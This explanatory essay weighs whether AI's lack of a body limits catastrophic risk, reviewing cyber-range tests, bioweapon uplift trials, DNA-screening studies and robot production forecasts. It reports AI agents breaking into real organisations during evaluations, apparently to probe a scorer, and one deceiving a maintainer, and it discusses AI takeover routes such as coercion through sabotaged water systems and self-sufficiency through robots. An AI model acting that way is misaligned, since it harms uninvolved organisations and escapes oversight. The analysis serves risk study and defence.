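| Range | Simulated target | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 by May. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
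| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview: none in April, 3 of 10 by May |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. It thinks the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", partly because more computing power or better software around the models could improve the results.

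The test was also easier than a real attack in several ways. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for an attack and responding to it. The network also had no real users or cloud services, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

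The lack of defenders matters because hacking skill and stealth may not improve together. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers separate tests by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as the 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may therefore be no better at evasion than Sol, even though it solved Zero Energy every time and Sol never did.

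Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh also expects models that anyone can download to have similar abilities during 2027. Attackers using those models would not need to get past a company's safeguards on its model.

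Zero Energy contains an office and research network but no industrial equipment, so it tests only the early stages of an attack on a power station. Real plants often combine machines of different ages and makers, and a model that can read the network map may still not know how a particular boiler will respond to a command. An attacker with only one chance would have to get this right without setting off an alarm, whereas a model on The Last Ones or Cooling Tower is not penalized for setting one off.

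Booz Allen Hamilton, an American contractor that sells cybersecurity services, has come closer to testing these later stages. In its laboratory, it built an isolated network to stand in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. AI models achieved all eight objectives the company set. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network into the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. A model also found that it could send commands to the controllers while showing operators false readings, which would make an attack harder to notice.

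The models mostly used the equipment's ordinary commands and default passwords, so a skilled engineer could have done the same, though probably more slowly. Firewalls and other defences delayed them, and in one run a setting on the equipment stopped a model from starting a motor remotely. A person also had to approve any physical action. The results are worrying evidence of how quickly AI can reach poorly protected equipment, but much weaker evidence that it could get past a chemical plant's safety systems and cause lasting damage. They also come from a company with a commercial interest in selling protection.

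Frenos, another security company, tested whether ten models could plan attacks on water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, and the best downloadable model did so 36% of the time. But the tests gave the models information about their targets, and some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the models did not have. Frenos did not claim that any of the models could find a target and carry out an attack without human direction.

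### AI agents in real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of them had run on 15 systems. AISI later had its own incident, in which one agent tried to deceive a software maintainer. According to CyberScoop, a private security tester has reported that its models also exploited systems on the open internet.

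These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can get into the computers of real organisations that no one chose as targets. They are weaker evidence that an agent could escape from a well-secured system. AISI stresses that its agents did not break out of their test environment, since they already had internet access.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported physical damage from any of these intrusions. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents were trying to solve computing problems and had no obvious reason to attack equipment. They mostly entered systems that might help them solve those problems. An agent able to break into a technology company could probably also reach some of the water controllers that hackers found on the open internet in July. Whether it could do much harm there would depend on the equipment and on how quickly staff switched to manual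 control.

### Robots, cars and drones

An intruder who took over a car, drone or household robot would gain something like a body, because these machines can move around, unlike a power station. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) note that millions of robots are already in use, counting driverless cars and drones. They warn that a single software update could one day be enough to make such machines serve a criminal, a hostile state or a misaligned AI.

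An AI could scale up much more easily by hijacking machines than by hiring people. An AI would have to persuade or deceive a thousand couriers one by one, but it might be able to take over a thousand cars at once if they shared a security flaw.

Vermeer and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which hijacked machines blow up fuel tanks and block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of America's container shipping. They add that repairs might be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people who know how to make them. This also weakens the claim that crews can always restore service by hand.

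The scenario doesn't specify who would obtain and load the explosives. If people had to do it, the attacker would face the usual problems of recruiting accomplices. Robots could do it only if they were much more dexterous than today's. Vermeer and colleagues are mainly worried about future robots that combine dexterous hands and high mobility with AGI, which they define as AI capable of any intellectual task a human can do. Today's driverless cars could block a road much more easily than they could carry out the rest of the plan.

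Vermeer and colleagues suggest starting with the robot's design, giving it only the hardware and software it needs for its job. A hijacked vacuum cleaner could then do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. One useful limit is on onboard computing power. A robot that cannot run a large AI model would need a network connection to get detailed guidance from one, and people could cut that connection.

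Proposed safeguards include good design, security requirements and, for the greatest dangers, legal bans. Governments could ban armed robots in civilian use or keep robots out of especially sensitive sites. They could also keep AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots, and allow software updates only through a cable while the robot is parked. Another proposal would block all wireless signals except those from authorised controllers, and require receivers that let people order a robot to keep away from a site or shut down safely.

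Some of these measures conflict. A receiver that lets the authorities stop a robot could give a hacker another way in. Requiring updates by cable protects a robot from strangers nearby, but if an intruder has altered the update at the manufacturer, every robot will still receive it when it charges. The rule would still help, because the robots would update over hours or days, which might give people time to notice the first few behaving strangely.

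Vermeer and colleagues accept that almost any effective restriction would have an economic cost, because the abilities that would make a hijacked robot dangerous also make it useful. They also expect that inspecting so many machines would be hard. They argue for acting now because few general-purpose robots exist yet, so changing the designs is still fairly cheap. The small number of robots also limits what an AI could do by hijacking them today.

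### Breaking infrastructure and running it

Hijacked cars could close a port, but they could not unload its ships. Power stations and factories are similar, because stopping one may take a single failure, while running one requires many things to keep working. Suppose that a plant has *n* essential functions, such as cooling and fuel supply, and that an intruder has an independent chance *p* of gaining control of each. If the loss of any one function stops the plant, the intruder's chances of being able to stop it and to run it are

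*P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ* and *P(run) = pⁿ*

If the plant has ten functions and the intruder has a 50% chance of controlling each, the intruder could stop the plant 99.9% of the time but run it only 0.1% of the time. Raising *p* to 90% would increase the chance of being able to run it to only about 35%. The numbers are invented, and the formula makes both sabotaging and running a plant look easier than they are. Real plants have backups that make sabotage harder, and even an intruder who controlled every function would still need somebody to deliver fuel and replace worn parts to keep the plant running.

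Causing a catastrophe through sabotage would take much more than stopping one plant. Crews repair the damage, so the attackers would have to keep stopping more plants. If they stop *a* plants a day and each takes *r* days to restore, about *a* × *r* plants are offline at any time. The British plant took four days to restore, so keeping 100 like it offline would require 25 successful attacks a day. If each took only six hours to restore, as in Ukraine, the attackers would need 400 a day.

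A human group would struggle to keep up repeated attacks on a power grid, but many copies of an AI model might manage it for a while. Operators would respond by fixing the weaknesses or disconnecting the controls from the network. Attackers could make each outage last much longer by destroying equipment, since a large transformer can take more than a year to replace, but they would usually have to get past safety systems to do so. A long outage across a whole country could kill very many people, because homes and hospitals would lose heating and clean water. To keep running, an AI would have to spare the regions that power its data centres, which it might manage if it understood the grid well enough.

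Sabotage could also help an AI take over without the AI having to run any infrastructure itself. If it could repeatedly cut off a city's water, it could threaten to do so unless people obeyed, and staff would keep the waterworks running because the city needs water. The threat would be much weaker if staff could disconnect the controls and run the waterworks by hand, which depends on companies keeping enough people who know how to do so.

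## Whether laboratory work still limits biological attack

Attackers who shut down power stations have to keep attacking, because crews repair the damage. A contagious disease needs no further effort from whoever released it, because infected people make more of the pathogen and spread it. If every case leads to two more, one infection becomes over a million new cases in the twentieth round. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, but a small amount of physical work could still kill very many people.

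Biological attack is the hardest case for the claim that AI's lack of a body limits catastrophic risk, because an attacker would need no robots, factories or lasting control over anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory. Catastrophe here means a mass-casualty event, so a pandemic would qualify even if, as is likely in RAND's scenario, some people survived. The risk depends on whether a few people could do the laboratory work and how much AI would help them.

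### Skill, materials and somewhere to work

Much of the skill in laboratory biology is tacit. An experienced biologist can often see through a microscope that cells are unhealthy, while a beginner may not notice until the cells die days later. An attacker also needs materials, and suppliers can refuse an order or ask what it is for. The attacker also has to pay for equipment and avoid becoming infected while handling a dangerous pathogen.

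The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several people who work on biological risk brought up Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995. The worry is that AI could make such attacks easier. But the cult is also a standard example of how hard biological attacks are to carry out. It had money and trained scientists, yet its attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

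SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks, thinks people rely too much on the difficulty of laboratory work to stop attackers. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists. It argues that the simplest kind of misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is weak protection. The paper may be right about what the work requires, but people who have done a procedure for years can forget how often beginners fail at it. In the largest trial so far, experts expected far more beginners to succeed than did so.

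### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

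The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teacher and no written instructions. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded in all three of the central tasks, which was the trial's main outcome.

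These figures do not show that AI made participants less likely to succeed, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Very few participants succeeded, although Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

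Other results were more favourable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model to estimate uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than without it. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

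If 10% of beginners succeed at a task using only the internet, the central estimate implies that about 14% would succeed with AI, with an interval of about 7% to 26%. AI might therefore have been a slight hindrance, made no difference, or helped considerably, although the estimated chance of some benefit is 85.5%. The interval makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely, at least for these people using these AI models.

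The uplift of 1.42 per task cannot be multiplied across tasks to get the uplift for completing all of them. In the same model, the estimated uplift for completing all three central tasks is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), whereas multiplying would give nearly 3. The gap is probably because the tasks are not independent. Someone careful enough to finish the hardest one would often have finished the others anyway.

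Even modest uplift could matter if many people try. If 100 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. Multiplying each person's chance by 1.42 raises that to 13.2%. If AI also led twice as many people to try, it would be about 25%. These numbers are invented, but participants with AI in the trial were more likely to start the tasks, which is some reason to take seriously the possibility that AI would increase the number of attempts.

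### Clumsy hands or bad advice

AI helps beginners much more when they work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison, beginners with AI outscored experts without it.

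The difference probably arises because text cannot teach manual techniques. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show the technique. Participants with AI also found it less useful in the eighth week than in the second.

But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe a new analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations, published in November 2026. They found that the models were frequently wrong, so even a beginner with perfect technique could have failed by following their advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in one of the tasks, where participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

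This matters because bad advice is much easier to fix than poor manual skill. The new analysis finds that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If wrong answers caused most of the failures in 2025, today's models might help beginners far more than the trial found. We can't tell from the conversations how many people would have succeeded with better advice, but one result suggests that tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle than expected. The researchers had thought that growing cells would be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without AI.

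Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The 2025 trial also provides little evidence about trained people, since it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a photo for the model to examine. More practice might have helped, although the heaviest users did no better than the others at growing cells.

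In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask participants to combine them into a single project. Even a participant who succeeded at every task would not have shown that they could set up a laboratory and do the work alone.

### What Anthropic reports about newer models

The main evidence on newer models comes from their developers, who mostly test whether AI helps people write plans. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

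In its June 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 because the company could not confidently rule this out. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. In September, it reached the same conclusions about both thresholds for Mythos 5.1, which was modestly more capable.

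The strongest evidence for CB-2 in June came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three biologists without relevant expertise produced better plans than all three with it. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five biologists, those with relevant expertise scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

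In another June test, five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They reported that it helped least with the physical work of acquisition and production, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work. The September card reports that people who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors, while others carry them forward. Both Anthropic's tests and the beginners' trial suggest that AI is more useful to people who already have some expertise.

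These are Anthropic's findings about its own products. The company has a commercial reason to conclude that a model is safe enough to release, but it also has a reason to be cautious, since an attack that used its model would be a disaster for the company. Outside specialists took part in some of the tests, but Anthropic interpreted the results. Treating a model as CB-1 is also a precaution, so it doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon with the model.

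Two earlier tests suggest that AI's measured usefulness depends on the task. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a 2024 trial of basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Claude helped. A later test gave people up to two days to write a plan for obtaining biological weapons, and those with newer models scored higher and made fewer serious errors. The newer models may explain part of the difference between the tests, but a good plan is also easier to produce than a working experiment.

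### Laboratories for hire

An attacker might avoid the need for manual laboratory skill by having a machine do the experiment. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and automated equipment carries them out. In 2022 The Guardian described one run by Strateos, where magnetic conveyor belts carried samples between workstations and robot arms loaded them into the instruments. Murugan (2025), in *The Risks and Rewards of Embodying Artificial Intelligence with Cloud‐Based Laboratories*, calls AI connected to such a laboratory "embodied" and expects it to produce in weeks results that might otherwise take years.

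In ordinary laboratories, automation mostly takes over repetitive steps. *Robots in the lab* (2026) reports that robots prepare samples overnight, software flags odd results, and instruments exchange data without a person prompting them. It also cites a shortage of skilled technicians as one reason laboratories are automating, which suggests that laboratories still need many technicians. Even in a highly automated laboratory, somebody has to unpack deliveries, refill supplies and repair robots. Cloud laboratories therefore mostly move this manual work to another building.

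This is still an important change for an attacker, because a skilled team employed by someone else would do the physical work. Scientists could already buy laboratory work from contract research organisations, but Freethink's *Cloud labs are the “ghost kitchens” of science* points out that these depend heavily on skilled staff. Staff who carry out an experiment themselves may notice that something is wrong with it, but a robot arm won't, so a more automated laboratory has to rely more on checking requests before the work starts.

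However, buying an experiment from a cloud laboratory is not always simple yet. The essay *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that people have exaggerated the number of these laboratories and how much they add to the risk today. A customer may need to spend weeks discussing with the staff how to fit an unusual experiment to the equipment, which would give the staff time to ask what the experiment was for.

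AI agents can do more of the computer work that comes before an experiment. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on specialist biology software and found that they could manage the first steps of using it, which might reduce the expertise an attacker needs. But Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence, as of October, that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent.

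### Checking orders and customers

AI advice can be copied endlessly, but an attacker still has to obtain physical materials. Suppliers can screen orders whether they come from a person or an AI, and however good the advice behind them was. Screening is therefore one of the few defences that would work against both human attackers and misaligned AI.

The essay on cloud laboratories recommends that these laboratories verify each customer's identity and check both the DNA the customer wants to use and the procedure they want to run. It adds that laboratories need common standards, preferably worldwide, because otherwise a customer rejected by one laboratory can try another. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that cloud laboratories pose problems for export controls, because a foreign customer may never need to import the controlled equipment.

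Screening depends on the people who follow up its warnings. Suppose a laboratory receives 100,000 requests a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to check about 1,000 false alarms to find the malicious one, and they might start approving requests too quickly. Better information about customers would make the checking easier, since most requests probably come from people the laboratory already knows.

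Governments have started to strengthen these checks. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and experts gave the rules "tempered praise", according to a headline from Science in Homeland Security Newswire's November digest. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND recommends screening the ingredients of possible weapons as only one layer of defence, alongside restricted access to AI, detection of misuse, and deterrence.

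AI might also help people get around screening. Anthropic has tested whether its models can design DNA orders that would escape notice and still work. In September, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets. Anthropic doubts that this test predicts real success and plans to drop it, so the result is weak evidence either way. More fundamentally, screening protects least against customers who have good reasons to order dangerous materials, which might include a biotechnology company that lets an AI run its purchasing.

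### A beginner, a trained group and an AI

Laboratory work holds back different attackers to very different degrees.

| Attacker | What AI seems to add | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Lone beginner | Good plans, modest help at the bench from 2025 models, unknown help from 2026 models | Practical skill, materials, equipment, noticing the AI's mistakes |
| Trained group | Faster research, knowledge from fields outside its own | Materials, failed experiments, secrecy |
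| AI acting through a service | Planning and ordering without a human expert | Customer checks, screening, the laboratory's staff, limits of automation |

The trial supports the claim that laboratory work still stops most beginners, even when someone else supplies the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence for the end of 2026, because its models were from mid-2025 and often gave wrong advice, and it does not show that lack of skill will keep protecting us. The argument that beginners cannot find out what to do already looks weak, given how well they perform with AI on computer-based tasks.

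The evidence is least reassuring for trained groups, which already have much of the practical skill that beginners lack. Anthropic expects AI to help well-resourced experts. Último Segundo reports that the company stopped several attempts by scientists this year to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Último Segundo doesn't say that any of the scientists intended harm. Boko Haram militants have also used several AI models, partly to design explosive devices, according to a University of Cambridge study reported by The Irish Times.

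Governments are the hardest to stop, since they can run their own laboratories and make many of their own materials. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Restricting access to AI may not work against states either. In June, Anthropic thought a determined and sophisticated government would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model.

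An AI that used a laboratory service would not need practical skill of its own, but it would depend on a business that can refuse the work. That protection comes from the rules and the people who enforce them, so it could disappear if laboratories automated their checks badly or asked fewer questions to attract customers. The protection would also fail if the AI recruited a trained biologist with a laboratory.

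The need for physical work therefore limits biological attack less than it limits any other catastrophe that AI might cause in the near term. The best-supported part of this limit is the difficulty of obtaining materials and getting experiments to work, especially for people without training. Repeating the trial with 2026 models, and adding a group with a year or two of laboratory experience, would show how much of that difficulty remains.

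## How fast robots could replace human hands

Laboratory staff can refuse an order, and power station crews can walk out. An AI would no longer depend on their consent if robots could do the same work. Factories would have to build enough robots, and the robots would have to keep working for months without people to fix faults such as a stuck gripper.

### What factories build now

It is easier to estimate how many robots the world could build than how good they will be. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates factory output of each kind of robot in 2025 and how fast that output has been growing.

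| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

Hijacked drones could do a lot of damage, but neither drones nor robot vacuum cleaners can replace a technician. Humanoid robots come closest, and if production kept doubling every six months, there would be about 75 million of them in 2031.

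Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend. Output can easily double when it starts from a few hundred, and most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. The largest maker, Unitree, sold more than 5,500 in 2025. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), 70 to 74% of these went to universities and research institutions, and only about 9%, or roughly 500 robots, to what the company counts as real industrial use. Universities will not keep doubling their orders twice a year. The trend for four-legged robots is probably a better guide, because companies buy them to do a job, such as inspecting or guarding a site.

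Company forecasts have been less reliable than the trend. Elon Musk predicted that thousands of Tesla's Optimus robots would be working in its factories by the end of 2025. In July 2026, Tesla had not disclosed any verified robots from its new production line, and Musk said that "there is no existing supply chain" for it.

### What happened when wars created demand

Demand for robots would be very different if they could do most manual work. To estimate how fast production might then grow, Denain and Rivière look at cases where a war suddenly made buyers want far more of a product. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last column divides the later figure by the earlier one.

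| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | About 4.7 |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

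They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the usual range, which leaves rubber well above it and drones a little below. They then imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, when factories are making humanoids at a rate of about 200,000 a year and output is growing about 2.5-fold each year. If the surge speeds growth up by a factor *s*, yearly output three years later is

*200,000 × (2.5 × s)³*

which is about 9 million when *s* is 1.4 and about 33 million when it is 2.2. Denain and Rivière give the range as 10 to 30 million.

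Because the formula cubes the growth rate, a small error in *s* makes a large difference. In the wartime cases, governments could also order car factories to make tanks, and robot makers might not get similar help. But a machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than a tank, so investors might solve problems that nobody has yet had a reason to solve. It is unclear which matters more.

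### Factories and gearboxes

The study also looks at which resources would run short. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if spending is unlimited, and more than two years in most Western countries, although an American car plant can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A large country could find that many workers, so the need for factories would delay the expansion more than limit it.

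Most parts of a humanoid robot are plentiful. For example, the world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers.

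The supply of two kinds of reducer limits how many humanoids can be built. The humanoid in the study has six planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. Factories make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids, or about 30 times the number built in 2025. The real limit is lower because other machines need reducers too.

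Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's latest hand has about 50 actuators, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. The same supply of parts could then make far fewer dexterous robots than clumsy ones.

This ceiling should rise, though. Factories can make reducers without clean rooms and to a precision of micrometres, rather than the nanometres that chips require. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on present plans, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times. Recent history gives some support to these forecasts. One Japanese company has 80 to 85% of the market for a third type of reducer, used in wrists and fingers, but a Chinese rival has gone from almost nothing to about 10% within a few years, according to Interesting Engineering. Magnets may be the more serious problem, according to the same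 report, because strong motors need rare-earth magnets and China has roughly 90% of rare-earth processing capacity. More investment would not quickly replace supplies lost to a Chinese export ban. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* also finds that suppliers of many critical parts are only beginning to prepare for large-scale production.

If demand surged at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Denain and Rivière think that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making more than 15 million would require unusual luck with reducers, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands.

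### Enough robots for what?

Billions of people do physical work, and at 10 million robots a year it would take a century to build even one billion. If output started at that rate and doubled every year after 2030, the total would pass a billion in early 2037, or in late 2038 if it started at 3 million a year. Both dates assume that no robot wears out.

But a self-sufficient AI would not have to replace everyone. Cotra spoke of millions of bodies. Making 3 million robots a year from 2031 would yield 18 million by the end of 2036, and making 10 million a year would yield 60 million. Cotra and Lee agreed that today's AI systems depend on roughly tens of millions of people, many of whom do work that an AI could drop if it were in a hurry. So if robots became good enough in 2027, production limits alone would probably not prevent AI from becoming self-sufficient by 2036.

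The study also leaves out two things that would speed up production. It assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion without AI directing it, and it mostly sets aside robots that help build more robots, a process that Binder and others have tried to model. Denain and Rivière expect this process to matter only after the first few waves of production, but that could still be well before 2036.

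The weak point is the date of the surge. Denain and Rivière assume, rather than predict, that robots will be able to do most manual work by the end of 2027. If robots could not do so until 2033, manufacturers would have only three years to respond before the end of 2036, and they would spend part of that time building factories.

### Poor brains or poor bodies

How soon robots become good enough depends on whether their main weakness is their "brains" or their bodies. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra leaned towards "brains", which better software could fix. If the problem is their bodies, somebody has to invent better ones first, and most robots built before then will be of little use.

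Remote control is some evidence for Cotra's view. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, observes that makers of humanoid robots show videos of them handling objects by themselves, but that a person controls the robot whenever the audience is live. If the same body works better with a human operator, the software must be part of the problem. But even then, the operator feels almost nothing of what the robot touches, and the robot is still slow.

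Lee worries that robot bodies wear out. He said a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Engineers do seem able to build durable robots, though. One of Brooks's own robots, a Sawyer, ran for 35,236 hours, or about four years nonstop, in an Oregon factory before its owner shut it down in late 2025. It is only one robot, and Brooks presumably mentions it because it lasted so well. A Sawyer also has no legs and only simple grippers. Fingers are more fragile, and Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed ones strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work.

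Lee also suggested that if robots were cheap and reliable, people could compensate for the robots' poor hands by redesigning other machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. This would help in a new factory, but an AI that had to maintain existing power stations would need hands that could work with the equipment already there.

### What Brooks thinks is missing

Brooks's main objection concerns touch. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do human jobs within decades. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a Swedish experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled, and took four times as long.

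Companies such as Tesla and Figure hoped to get around this by training robots on videos of people using their hands. They were following the approach that worked for speech, images and text, where AI systems learned from huge amounts of data with few rules written by programmers. Brooks replies that these successes depended on older technology for capturing the right signal. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound listeners need to understand speech, and writing had already turned language into symbols. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch, so a video of a hand leaves out much of what the person is responding to.

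In a comment under the essay, one reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her movements are very different from other people's and that she could not do most factory work at the usual speed. Another reader thought that other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound, might replace touch, as radar helps driverless cars to see. Brooks said he was not arguing against that, only against relying on ordinary cameras. His argument is about one way of training robots, and it is weaker if companies start to collect better data.

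The woman in the match experiment did light the match, although losing touch made her slow and clumsy. A robot that took four times as long could still be useful if it worked through the night. Binder's example of amputees who farm and weld with metal hooks also suggests that useful work is possible without touch. Touch probably matters most where workers cannot see what they are doing, such as when they reach behind a panel to connect a cable, and repair work involves a lot of that.

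Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands throughout the near term and beyond 2036, although it may improve markedly. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept to his forecast that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. He has decades of experience, but his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money. Even if he is right, a robot hand far less dexterous than a human one could still change a fuse.

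Brooks's other concern is safety. Walking robots balance by putting a lot of energy into their legs, and a full-sized one that falls can injure anybody nearby, so he advises people to stay three metres away. This is a good reason to expect slow adoption in homes and hospitals, but it would not hold back an AI if there were no people left to protect.

### What robots do without help

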